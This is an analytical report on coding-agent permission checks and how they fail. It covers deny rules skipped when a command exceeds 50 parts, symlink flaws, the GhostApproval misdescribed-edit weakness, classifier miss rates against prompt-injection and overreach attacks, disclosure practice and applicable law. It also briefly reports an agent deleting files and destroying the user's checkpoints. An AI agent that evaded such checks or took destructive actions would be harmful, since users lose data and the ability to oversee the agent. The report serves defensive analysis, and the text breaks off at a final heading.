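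The first option is the safest way to continue, so it should be the default. Once the agent has split the command, Claude Code can check every part and will refuse `npm publish` as usual if it finds it. The third option lets users refuse what the agent is trying to do, not just this command.

The rewritten notice has about 90 words, compared with 15 in the original, and takes more than 20 seconds to read. That is reasonable for a notice about an ignored deny rule but too long for one about a skipped formatting check. Before relying on the wording, a maker should test it and count how many dangerous commands and how many harmless ones people refuse.

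If Claude Code checked deny rules on every part of a command first, as Adversa proposed, this notice would rarely be necessary. Only the slower analysis would be incomplete, and the tool could report that no deny rule matched, then ask about whatever remained uncertain. The prompt would be easier to justify because it would no longer override a refusal.

### The same event in an automated build

Nobody can choose an option during a nightly build, so the notice has to reach other software first and a person later. Build systems use a program's exit code, the number it returns when it finishes, to determine whether to continue. According to Anthropic, Claude Code returns 0 after a successful run and another number after a failed one.

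Claude Code can report a run as successful even though it refused part of the work. *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide from Claude CLI Mastery, shows the output of a run in which Claude Code refused to write a file outside the project folder. The output gave the overall result as "success", reported no error and listed the refusal in a separate field. This makes sense if success means that the agent reached the end and explained what had happened. But a script that reads only the overall result would carry on as if Claude Code had written the file.

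The entry for the refusal contained the tool and the full text that the agent had wanted to write, but no separate field for the reason. A program therefore could not use the entry to distinguish a rule that had worked from a check that had not finished. For the April case, a more useful record would be:

```
result:             incomplete
command_ran:        no
reason:             could not check deny rules
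detail:             51 parts, limit 50
rules_not_applied:  npm publish (user), git push (company)
build_step:         release
next_action:        split the command and repeat this step
```

The separate `result` and `reason` fields let a script respond to an incomplete check without parsing English. The person who investigates in the morning can use `command_ran` to see whether they have lost work or may have been harmed, and `build_step` to see which later results they should not trust. If the record includes the command itself, the tool should mask any passwords in it.

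The tool should keep these records where the agent cannot change them. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted large numbers of files and then crashed, destroying the checkpoints the user needed to recover them.

A log is not enough on its own because few people look at one. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of their survey respondents wanted persistent records or audit logs, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they log or audit what agents do. The exit code and any alert should therefore depend on how the event ended.

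| How the event ended | Exit code | Who gets an alert |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finished the check on a second attempt | 0 | Nobody |
| The tool blocked the action, and the agent completed the work another way that the tool could check | 0, with a line in the summary | Nobody |
| The tool blocked the action, and the work remains undone | Non-zero | The developer responsible for the build |
| The tool could not apply a company rule and blocked the action | Non-zero if the work remains undone | The administrator, in a daily summary |
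| The action ran without a complete check | Non-zero, and the run stops | The developer and the administrator, at once |

The tool's maker should reserve an exit code for incomplete checks so that a build system can tell them apart from failed tests. Repeated events need only one alert, and the log can hold the details.

The administrator's alert should include the version of the tool and the number of machines affected, which an individual developer usually cannot see. One command that is too long for the check may be an accident, but 40 machines reaching the same limit in one night could mean that a new release has changed the check or that someone is trying to exploit it.

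## What makers publish about limits, error rates and repairs

An administrator who receives such an alert will want to know whether the maker has documented the limit and whether a newer version removes it. The documentation should describe the limit, and an advisory or release note should list any fix. Makers differ in what they publish, and what Anthropic publishes also varies from flaw to flaw.

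### What the documentation covers

The table compares five coding agents. GitHub Copilot's coding agent works on GitHub's servers and submits its changes for a person to review. Antigravity is Google's agent-based code editor. The Codex entries reflect OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026. The Copilot and Antigravity entries, and the one on Cursor's rules, reflect what those makers published in 2025. Where an entry is marked "Not established", the answer may still be elsewhere in the maker's documentation.

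| Tool | What the check skips | What happens when the check fails | Whether a rule is a security boundary | How often the check errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Read-only commands, most project edits and other listed exceptions | Usually blocks or asks, depending on the cause | Command rules are not | Rates on several test sets |
| Codex | Automatic review skips everything inside the sandbox | Blocks the action | Review is no guarantee; the sandbox enforces the limits | Rates on several test sets |
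| Copilot coding agent | The network firewall does not cover some processes | Not established | The firewall is not a complete defence | Not established |
| Cursor | Not established | Uses a backup model; no stated rule if that fails too | The list of allowed commands is best-effort | Not established |
| Antigravity | Not established | Not established | Google published a list of known weaknesses | Not established |

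Anthropic and OpenAI answer all four questions, though not in one place. The table leaves out a useful GitHub feature. When GitHub's firewall blocks a connection, Copilot's pull request (the proposed change that a person reviews) shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so the reviewer sees the notice alongside the work it affects.

Claude Code's documentation used to say less about which commands run without asking permission. In August 2025, Anthropic said that the default mode asked for permission the first time the agent used each tool. Freitag, a developer who also works in security, tested the tool that month and found that several read-only commands ran without a prompt. He could not find a published list of them. When he retested in October, Claude Code asked first in some of the cases that had surprised him. Anthropic now names more than a dozen commands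 that run without a prompt. It says users cannot change the set but can restore the prompt for any of them with an ask or deny rule. The list begins with the word "includes", so it may still be partial.

On the same page, Anthropic warns that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and directs readers to the sandbox. This is the plainest statement of a limit in any of this documentation.

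Other disclaimers are just as true but less useful, because they give users nothing specific to do. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI warns in an app menu that "Auto-review can make mistakes". Snowflake, a data company with its own coding agent, says that its auto mode "isn't a security boundary". OpenAI gives more useful guidance on one of Codex's network checks. In a few lines, it says that the check is best-effort, that a lookup which fails or times out blocks the connection, and that anyone worried about hostile name servers should add controls at a lower level.

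A maker may also document a gap that the software itself should report. Claude Code accepts a file rule written for its Write tool but never applies it, because it checks file access only against rules for Edit and Read. Anthropic mentions a startup warning for misspelled tool names, but none for this mistake. A user who writes a deny rule this way could wrongly believe that it protects a folder. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, Codex rejects write rules that it cannot enforce on the user's system, so the user learns of the problem while setting up the rule.

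Readers can also easily miss a limit that is on a different page from the promise it qualifies. Anthropic writes on one page that deny rules block actions in every permission mode. Its page on rules adds an exception for mods, which are extensions that can answer permission checks. On a computer without company settings or a company login, a mod the user has installed can approve an action that a deny rule refuses.

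Codex has a less obvious gap of this kind. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex splits a simple chain of commands into parts and applies the strictest rule that matches any of them, but treats a more complex script as a single command. OpenAI calls this conservative, which is correct for allow rules, because approving one command doesn't approve the others. But it seems to weaken rules that forbid a command, since Codex no longer checks each part against them. The Claude Code flaw of April came from the same difference between the two kinds of rule. The consequences are milder in Codex, where the rules govern only what may run outside the sandbox, but OpenAI doesn't mention the difference.

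OpenAI also discloses a limit on one of Codex's checks. A user can deny access to every file whose name matches a pattern, and on some systems Codex searches for those files before it starts the sandbox. The user can set how many folder levels it searches with `glob_scan_max_depth`, and OpenAI warns that a larger value can mean more work at startup. The setting's documentation would be better if it also said what happens to matching files below that depth, which the search would presumably miss.

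Both companies publish the instructions their reviewers follow. Codex's default policy is in its public code, and Claude Code prints its own rules on request. The companies disclose more than the earlier argument for keeping a classifier's exact signals private would require, which suggests that neither relies much on attackers not knowing the policy.

### Published error rates

Few makers publish safety results for their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents that Leon Staufer and colleagues released in February 2026, found that 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no published testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents that the researchers considered most autonomous, only four, including Claude Code and Codex, came with safety evaluations of the agent itself.

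The figures below come from Anthropic (March and August) and from Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI (April). A miss is a harmful action that the check allowed.

| Check | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that exceeded what the user authorised | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out | Missed 5.7% |
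| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 12% before changes, 7% after |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved | Refused 0.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through hostile instructions | Missed 0.7% in three categories, 9.8% in all categories |
| Codex | The hard version of MonitoringBench | Missed 3.9% |

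These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two tools. OpenAI measured Codex's 9.7% on overreach with invented incidents, while Anthropic measured Claude Code's 17% with real ones. Anthropic's set was also very small. Its nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes OpenAI's figure. OpenAI doesn't state how many cases its percentages represent, so nobody can calculate a similar range for Codex.

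The choice of attack categories matters just as much. OpenAI's best result, a 0.7% miss rate, covers attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload files. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that the rate rises to 9.8% when they include destructive deletions and data tampering. They add that the reviewer mostly allowed those cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. Those decisions may be right, but the choice of categories still changed the miss rate fourteenfold. On MonitoringBench, the reviewer succeeds if it would reject any action in a harmful sequence, which is easier than catching one particular action.

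False alarms are equally hard to compare, because a maker can make its check look less intrusive by counting actions the check never examined. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests it reviewed but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions never left the sandbox. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% is between the two.

The fall from 12% to 7% followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the user's environment. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those that the earlier version caught.

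If the classifier originally missed 12 of every 100 unseen attacks, it would now catch six of those 12 and miss about two of the other 88, leaving roughly eight misses. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the examples that Anthropic studied. But repairing a classifier can also create new misses, like the two in this example, which a drop in the overall miss rate does not reveal. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were deliberately malicious and that 7% is not the miss rate on ordinary work. It does not give false-alarm rates from before and after the changes, so users cannot tell whether the classifier also became more likely to block harmless actions.

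The commissioned comparison with Codex needs the most careful reading. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent would read. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's model under automatic review. Anthropic reports that without those safeguards, the average success rate was only 0.09% against its own models, compared with 19.03% (137 of 720 attempts) against OpenAI's.

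If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attempts, a 0.09% success rate is two successes out of 2,160. Auto mode could therefore have prevented at most two, so the test provides almost no evidence of how much the classifier adds. In Codex, switching from full access to automatic review prevented 95 of 137 successful attacks, or 69%, although the sandbox may account for some of the reduction. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models more than the complete products, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools and left out the makers' browser safeguards.

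Zero successful attacks in 720 independent attempts would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4% at the usual 95% confidence level. But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent. If only the 72 scenarios count as independent tests, attacks could still succeed in about 4% of new scenarios of the same kind. Less than three weeks after Anthropic published the result, a researcher reported a different kind of successful attack on auto mode (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*).

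Some published error rates measure the model rather than the safety check. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of hostile instructions sent directly in chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in content that agents process. These figures help a buyer choose a model, but they don't show how often a safety check would stop the action that follows such a failure.

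Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the share of checks that are incomplete. Trębacz and colleagues list what OpenAI monitors in production, including approvals, refusals, delays and users' overrides, but the list omits timeouts and failed reviews. The missing share matters because the published miss rates describe checks that finished. Let *f* be the share of checks on harmful actions that do not finish, and *m*, as before, the share of harmful actions that a finished check catches. If the tool runs unchecked actions, the overall miss rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *m*). If it blocks them, the rate is (1 − *f*)(1 − *m*).

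| Share of checks that do not finish | Misses if the tool fails open | Misses if the tool fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2% | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| 50% | 55.5% | 5.5% |

The table uses the 89% catch rate from Anthropic's study with paid testers, and the values of *f* are invented. When *f* is 2%, the fallback makes little difference. When it is 50%, which an attacker might achieve by choosing actions that exceed a limit, users can learn almost nothing from the published error rate about a tool that fails open. Claude Code and Codex normally block an action when their reviewer gives no verdict, so for them a high *f* would mostly mean lost work. Publishing *f* would still help users see how often to expect that loss.

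### A repair with an advisory

Anthropic has announced the repair of a fault in Claude Code's deny rules, which users set to block the tool's access to files. The fault's public identifier is CVE-2026-25724. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), the record in the US government's vulnerability database, Claude Code could still read a denied file through a symbolic link, which is a file that redirects to another file.

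GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reproduces the advisory, which lists all versions before 2.1.7 as affected and 2.1.7 as the fix. It thanks the researcher who reported the flaw, says users with standard automatic updates already have the fix, and advises everyone else to update. An administrator can follow this advice without understanding how the flaw works.

GitLab also sells a scanner that checks the software in a project against GitLab's advisory database. A company that still runs version 2.1.6 in an automated build can therefore get a warning even if nobody there has read the advisory. Such scanners don't normally use release notes, so someone has to read each note and recognise that it concerns security.

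Anthropic seems to have waited for users to update before it published the details. The record appeared on 6 February 2026, and by the previous day Claude Code had reached version 2.1.32, many releases after the fix. The danger to users who have not updated can justify a short delay like this.

Even this advisory doesn't explain how users could find out whether Claude Code had read a denied file before the repair. GitHub, which issued the flaw's ID number, rated its severity 2.3 out of 10, or low, while GitLab rated it 7.5, or high. They used different versions of the scoring system and different assumptions. GitHub assumed that an attack needed particular conditions and some involvement by the user, and that little confidential information would leak. GitLab assumed no user involvement and a serious leak. A team that immediately repairs only high-severity flaws would repair this one right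 away under GitLab's score but postpone it under GitHub's.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) records an earlier flaw of this kind, from an advisory published four months before, in October 2025. Claude Code did not account for links when it checked deny rules. Either the first repair was incomplete or a similar fault appeared later. An administrator could notice this pattern much more easily from two advisories than from two scattered lines in release notes, and could then move sensitive files out of the agent's reach.

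### Repairs without one

Anthropic announces other repairs less formally. Its March and April release notes include several fixes to deny rules, and the 2.1.90 note mentions the supposed repair of the April flaw in only a phrase.

Some repairs also appear as short remarks in the documentation. Anthropic notes that before version 2.1.268, a deny rule whose path went through a linked folder did not apply to a path that used the folder's real location. It also notes that before version 2.1.236, a broad allow rule for one tool let its commands skip the classifier in auto mode. Unlike many release notes, these remarks identify the affected versions, but they don't cite an advisory or give a severity. Users will see them only while reading about the feature concerned.

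| | Advisory for CVE-2026-25724 | Remark about version 2.1.268 |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the failure | Yes | Yes |
| Names the repaired version | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a severity | Yes, though scores differ | No |
| Tells users what to do | Yes | No |
| Reaches security scanners | Yes | Not from the remark itself |

Both repairs concern deny rules that failed because of links, so the difference in treatment is hard to explain from the outside. The source of the report may matter. Both deny-rule advisories credit an outside researcher, who would expect public acknowledgement and might publish the flaw anyway. Anthropic faces no such pressure when its own engineers find a fault. Three or four cases are too few to establish this as a practice, and Anthropic may have judged the later fault less serious.

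Claude Code changes so often that administrators would soon stop reading advisories if they received one for each small correction to a permission check. A release note is enough for a fault that made the tool stricter than intended, such as the expired login token that caused auto mode to deny actions. But if a released version ignored a deny rule, users need to know the affected versions and the fix, regardless of who found the fault.

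### GhostApproval and the makers' responses

*GhostApproval*, published by the security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, describes a weakness that Wiz found in six coding agents. A harmless-looking file in a project could be a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, the approval dialog named the project file, but the edit changed the sensitive one. Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf made the change before the user could refuse it, and Augment showed no dialog.

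| Maker and tool | Reported to the maker | Result by 8 July | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer) | 5 March | Fixed after 83 days | CVE-2026-12958 |
| Google (Antigravity) | 26 February | Fixed after 85 days | Pending |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed after 98 days | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | 12 February | No fix after 146 days | None listed |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | No fix after 128 days | None listed |
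| Anthropic (Claude Code) | 14 February | Called it outside its threat model | None listed |

The three makers that fixed the flaw differed in how soon they had a CVE number for it. According to Wiz, Cursor published its number on the day it released the fix, Amazon received one almost four weeks after its fix, and Google was still considering one after almost seven weeks. Users who installed the update to Google's Antigravity were protected, but there was no CVE entry yet to warn those who hadn't. Cognition took 113 days to acknowledge the report. Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* reported that Cognition and Augment had then gone quiet, which left their users potentially exposed.

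Other researchers found the same pattern during those months. The Hacker News reports that Adversa AI published a similar finding in May about six agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and that Cursor's advisory also credits a team at Cato AI Labs. There was no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack. But several teams had found the weakness within a few months, so a maker could not safely assume that attackers had missed it.

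Anthropic rejected the report the day after Wiz submitted it, saying the user had consented twice, first by confirming trust in the folder at the start of the session and then by approving the edit. A threat model is a maker's statement of the attacks it intends to prevent, and Anthropic's did not include attacks in which the user approves an action inside a malicious folder. One practical reason to exclude them is that a trusted project can harm its user in more ways than a coding agent can detect, for example through its build scripts.

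Wiz replied that consent requires accurate information. If the dialog names one file and the edit changes another, the user has formally agreed to the edit without deciding anything about the file it changes. Wiz also pointed out that the agent's reasoning had sometimes identified the real target, but the dialog left it out.

Wiz has the better argument about the dialog. A user who trusts a folder is judging its contents, but the toolmaker controls what the dialog displays. Anthropic's first reason might excuse a failure to detect a malicious project, but it doesn't explain why the user's second consent should count when the tool misdescribed the action. Wiz's point that most of the makers treated the problem as a vulnerability is less persuasive, since a majority can be overcautious. Wiz also sells software that detects such attacks, and Google, one of the six makers, agreed in 2025 to buy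 Wiz.

Published accounts leave the history of Anthropic's own repair unclear. Wiz found that later versions of Claude Code warned users about links, and suggested that its report might have prompted the change. On 7 July Anthropic replied that it had added the warning in version 2.1.32, on 5 February, after an internal review and nine days before Wiz submitted its report. It also said that an earlier refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. Yet Wiz lists a higher-numbered version, 2.1.42, as the one affected. Perhaps the new warning didn't appear in the situation Wiz tested, or Wiz recorded the wrong version.

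According to Anthropic, Claude Code's editing tools now refuse to write to a file that is itself a link and direct the agent to the real file. In auto mode, if a linked folder would take an edit outside the project and no allow rule covers it, the user gets a prompt that names the real location. This is close to what Wiz recommended, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the old behaviour was a vulnerability. Because Anthropic called its change routine hardening, it did not announce a flaw, and people on older versions had to learn from Wiz that their dialogs could name the wrong file.

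### Whether a deliberate limit is a vulnerability

A deliberate cap on a slow check may count as a vulnerability, though an engineer might reasonably think otherwise because the cap isn't a coding error. The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, or as conditions that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. ISO/IEC 29147, the international standard on vulnerability disclosure, similarly refers to behaviour that violates such a policy. Neither definition depends on whether the maker intended the behaviour.

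A deny rule is an explicit security policy that the user writes in a form the maker provides. A limit in the safety check therefore matters mainly if it allows something the rule forbids.

| Deliberate limit | Does it break a security policy? | Suitable way to tell users |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 parts, a prompt replaces a deny rule | Yes, because the rule promised a refusal | Advisory |
| A review times out and the tool blocks the action | No | Documentation and a runtime notice |
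| Edits inside the project skip the classifier | No, if the documentation says so | Documentation |
| The user limits how deeply Codex searches for denied files | No, if the user understands the effect | The description of the setting |

By this reasoning, the April flaw was a vulnerability, even though the cap was a sensible response to a frozen interface. Anthropic's practice supports this view: it issued two advisories for deny rules that failed because of links, and the user loses the same protection when a rule fails because a command is too long.

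Severity scores already account for a user's involvement. GitHub assumed some involvement when it scored CVE-2026-25724, which lowered the score but did not disqualify the flaw. Anthropic could object that a person still had to approve the command, as it argued about GhostApproval, but the objection fails for this reason. It also fails where an administrator, rather than the employee, wrote the rule.

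A second objection is that Anthropic says its command rules are not a security boundary. The two advisories concerned file rules, so they don't fully answer this objection. A documented limit changes what users can reasonably expect, and a maker should not need a CVE number for behaviour it clearly described in advance. But a security policy can also be implicit, so a maker can't avoid every advisory with a disclaimer when a setting called "deny" still implies a refusal.

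The maker of a tool usually decides first whether a flaw in it should get a vulnerability identifier. Researchers can dispute that decision or publish their findings without an identifier, as Wiz did with Claude Code. Apart from any statutory duty to report flaws, the system therefore depends heavily on makers being willing to classify their own choices as vulnerabilities.

Deliberate limits are also poorly suited to coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time to repair it. Google's security research team, Project Zero, made 90 days a common deadline. The delay makes sense because the maker has usually just learned of the flaw. But a maker knows about a deliberate limit from the day it writes the code and could document it in the same release. If nobody noticed that the limit also disabled deny rules, as probably happened in April, the maker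 may still need time to repair the rules, but it has no similar reason to delay documenting the limit.

An advisory for the April flaw could have been as short as the one for CVE-2026-25724. It would have needed the first and last affected versions, one sentence explaining that the tool could ask the user to approve a very long command it should have refused, and advice to update or turn on the sandbox.

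## What the law requires

Most of the notices and advisories described so far are voluntary. As of December 2026, no general law in the United States or the European Union requires a coding agent to tell its user each time a check is incomplete. But some laws apply if the maker has made a false promise about the check, the gap causes a loss, or an attacker exploits the gap.

Suppose Lena runs a small firm that stores family photo albums for its customers. The maker of her coding agent has capped its command analysis at 50 parts to stop the interface freezing. The maker promises in its documentation that deny rules always apply, and Lena has written one to block the command that deletes the albums. The agent mistakenly includes that command in a line with 60 parts. The tool skips the deny rules, and the line runs and deletes the albums. Recovery costs the firm $40,000, and some photos are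 permanently lost.

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Lena's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (US) | Almost any business | In force | Probably deceptive |
| Product liability (US states) | Makers and sellers of products | In force, but unsettled for software | Uncertain |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the largest AI models | In force since 1 January 2026 | Almost certainly outside |
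| Consumer law (EU) | Businesses that sell to consumers | In force | Does not protect the firm |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makers of products, including software | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Excludes the firm's loss; its customers might claim |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Clearly applies only if an attacker used the gap |
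| AI Act (EU) | Providers and users of AI systems | Partly in force | Little bearing |

### When the documentation is wrong

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the agency's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The agency doesn't have to show that the practice actually misled anyone.

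The promise to Lena seems to meet all three. It is an express statement, and it is false for long commands. The FTC judges a claim by its effect on the group the seller is addressing, so it would ask how a reasonable developer understands "deny rules always apply". Developers know that software has faults, which helps the maker a little, but "always" rules out an exception that the maker built in. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, though a company can offer evidence against this. Lena may have read the documentation only after she subscribed, but the test also covers claims that affect how customers use a product. The 1983 statement gives the example of a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter.

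The case would be harder if the maker had promised nothing in the documentation. According to the FTC, leaving out information that would have helped customers is not always deceptive. An omission is deceptive if it leaves people with a false belief that the seller's words or the product itself created. A setting called "deny" arguably creates such a belief, although the agency might want a survey or other evidence of what users expect. Users who have never heard of a check have no false belief about it for the maker to correct.

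Silence can be unfair even when it is not deceptive. In 1984, the FTC found that International Harvester had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks and had not adequately warned farmers. It held that this silence was unfair but not deceptive. Under the current statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Lena could not guard against a gap she didn't know about. The maker could cite the tool's responsiveness as a benefit, but skipping the deny rules probably added little to it, as in the April case.

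A general disclaimer would probably not protect the tool's maker. The 1983 statement says that fine print and pro forma disclaimers may not correct a misleading claim. It cites the case of Listerine, whose maker admitted that the mouthwash did not absolutely prevent colds but then promised fewer of them. A notice that the tool "can make mistakes" has the same weakness when the next page says that deny rules always apply.

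The FTC has brought several cases over exaggerated security claims. *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc* is its complaint against a web hosting company with about five million customers, which had advertised a security team that monitored customers' sites around the clock. The FTC alleged that before 2020 GoDaddy reviewed the logs of one of its main hosting services only occasionally and by hand, and that its monitoring software was not set up to raise alerts until spring 2020. Intruders repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and 2022. The FTC made its order final on 21 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *FTC Action Against GoDaddy Reinforces Urgency of Strong Data Security Practices*. The order forbids GoDaddy from misrepresenting its security and requires an independent assessment every two years, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2025).

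As in Lena's case, a company advertised a protection it didn't fully provide. But GoDaddy's alleged failures were numerous and lasted for years, while the maker in Lena's case has one false sentence and one cap. The GoDaddy case also ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning.

A 2020 FTC complaint against Zoom, the video-calling company, describes something closer to a silent trade-off. Apple's Safari browser asked users to confirm before a web link opened the Zoom app. The FTC alleged that Zoom had installed software on Mac computers that bypassed this prompt without adequate notice or consent, and charged this as unfair. The bypass saved users a click but removed a protection without their knowledge. The complaint also alleged that Zoom had exaggerated its encryption. Zoom settled the case.

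A tool that blocks actions without explanation can also cause legal trouble. Mondaq's *What The Platform Says. What The Platform Does* describes an FTC complaint against Grubhub, a food delivery company, whose fraud detection system blocked customers with large gift-card balances. Grubhub did not tell these customers that it had blocked them or how to object, which the FTC called unfair. The complaint suggests that a coding agent that blocks work when its safety check is incomplete should also tell users it has done so.

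Lena cannot sue under section 5, because only the FTC enforces it. The agency is unlikely to act over a single lost database, though it might if many customers had relied on the same promise. State consumer laws often let customers sue, but they differ on whether a business can.

In July 2026 the FTC proposed guidance on AI, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It mainly concerns companies that secretly steer a model's answers towards ideological goals, but some of its reasoning would also apply to safety checks. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal suggests that a disclosure buried in terms of service may not be enough, and that misstating how often a system produces false answers may be deceptive. A maker that published a misleadingly low error rate for its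 classifier could face a similar charge.

The think tank TechFreedom (2026) objects that the proposal departs from the 1983 statement by also relying on what AI companies have implied about their products. This objection would matter little in Lena's case, because the promise was explicit. The new statement was still a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

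### Whether a developer counts as a consumer

In American deception cases, it makes little difference that Lena uses the tool for work. The FTC's complaint against GoDaddy involved a service whose typical customers were small businesses. In September 2026, FleetCor, a payments company, settled FTC claims that it had misrepresented fuel savings to small businesses and charged them hidden fees. Mondaq's *FTC Updates (September 14–25, 2026)* (2026) reports a $100 million judgment against the company and its chief executive.

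The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC) forbids businesses from omitting material information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information or presenting it unclearly also counts as an omission. The rule covers decisions about whether to keep a product as well as whether to buy it. It protects only consumers, defined as people acting outside their trade, business, craft or profession, so it would cover a student who builds a family website with the agent but not Lena.

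Other rules give professional developers some protection. Directive 2006/114/EC forbids advertising that misleads businesses, and a promise on a product page could count as advertising. National law may go further; Germany's law against unfair competition, for example, covers withholding important information from business customers as well as consumers. Whether Lena can complain about an omission therefore depends partly on where she works.

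The student also has rights under the Digital Content Directive (2019/770). Software must match the contract's description and have the qualities, including security, that consumers can reasonably expect. If it doesn't, they can ask the seller to fix it and may later be entitled to a lower price or to end the contract. A seller can supply less than consumers would normally expect only if it tells the buyer specifically what is missing and the buyer expressly and separately accepts this. A sentence in the documentation about a 50-part limit would not meet that condition.

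### Who pays for the lost albums

In most American states, a maker can be liable for harm that a reasonable warning would have prevented. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting them makes the product not reasonably safe. The duty to warn can also arise after the sale. To decide whether it did, a court applying the Restatement asks whether the seller knew or should have known of a substantial risk, whether it could identify users who were probably unaware of the risk, whether a warning would reach them in a form they could act on, and whether the risk justified the burden of warning them.

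The maker of a coding agent could easily meet most of those conditions. It can show a message in the tool, and a customer with a deny rule can respond by turning on a sandbox. If the maker's engineers knew that long commands skipped deny rules, Lena would have a strong argument that they should have warned her.

Lena would first have to persuade a court that software is a product. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but allows other things to count if they are distributed and used in much the same way. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat the contents of a mushroom guide as a product, but suggested that software that fails to do what its designers intended might be different. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot app, where the claims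 concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. This distinction helps Lena because the failure to apply a deny rule is a fault in how the tool works.

The type of loss is another obstacle. Product liability normally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance disputes, about whether lost data counts as property damage. If a court decides it doesn't, Lena's $40,000 loss is purely financial and her claim depends on her contract with the maker.

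The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) defines software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. A coding agent may have a new version every few days, so the parties to a claim may dispute which directive applies. Under the new directive, an update counts as a new product only if it substantially modifies the old one.

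A court would ask whether the tool was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The answer depends partly on how the maker presented the tool, so the promise that deny rules always apply counts against the maker. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A coding agent has other purposes, but a claimant could argue that preventing damage is the only purpose of the part that applies deny rules. The claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

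However, the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, so Lena's firm cannot use it to recover its $40,000. Even if Lena were a freelancer who had lost both business files and holiday pictures, she could recover nothing for files she used partly for work.

Her customers have a better argument, because they are private individuals and the lost pictures were their own. The maker could reply that the firm was using the pictures professionally by storing them for a fee, and no court has yet ruled on this point under the new directive. Customers who kept copies would have little to claim, because according to the directive's preamble, losing data does not automatically cause a material loss if the owner can get it back at no cost.

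The directive also provides for disclosure, but only in court. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, such as the internal ticket that explains the cap. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the maker rebuts this. Users might therefore learn through a lawsuit about a limit they could not have found in the documentation.

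### Duties to inform users and authorities

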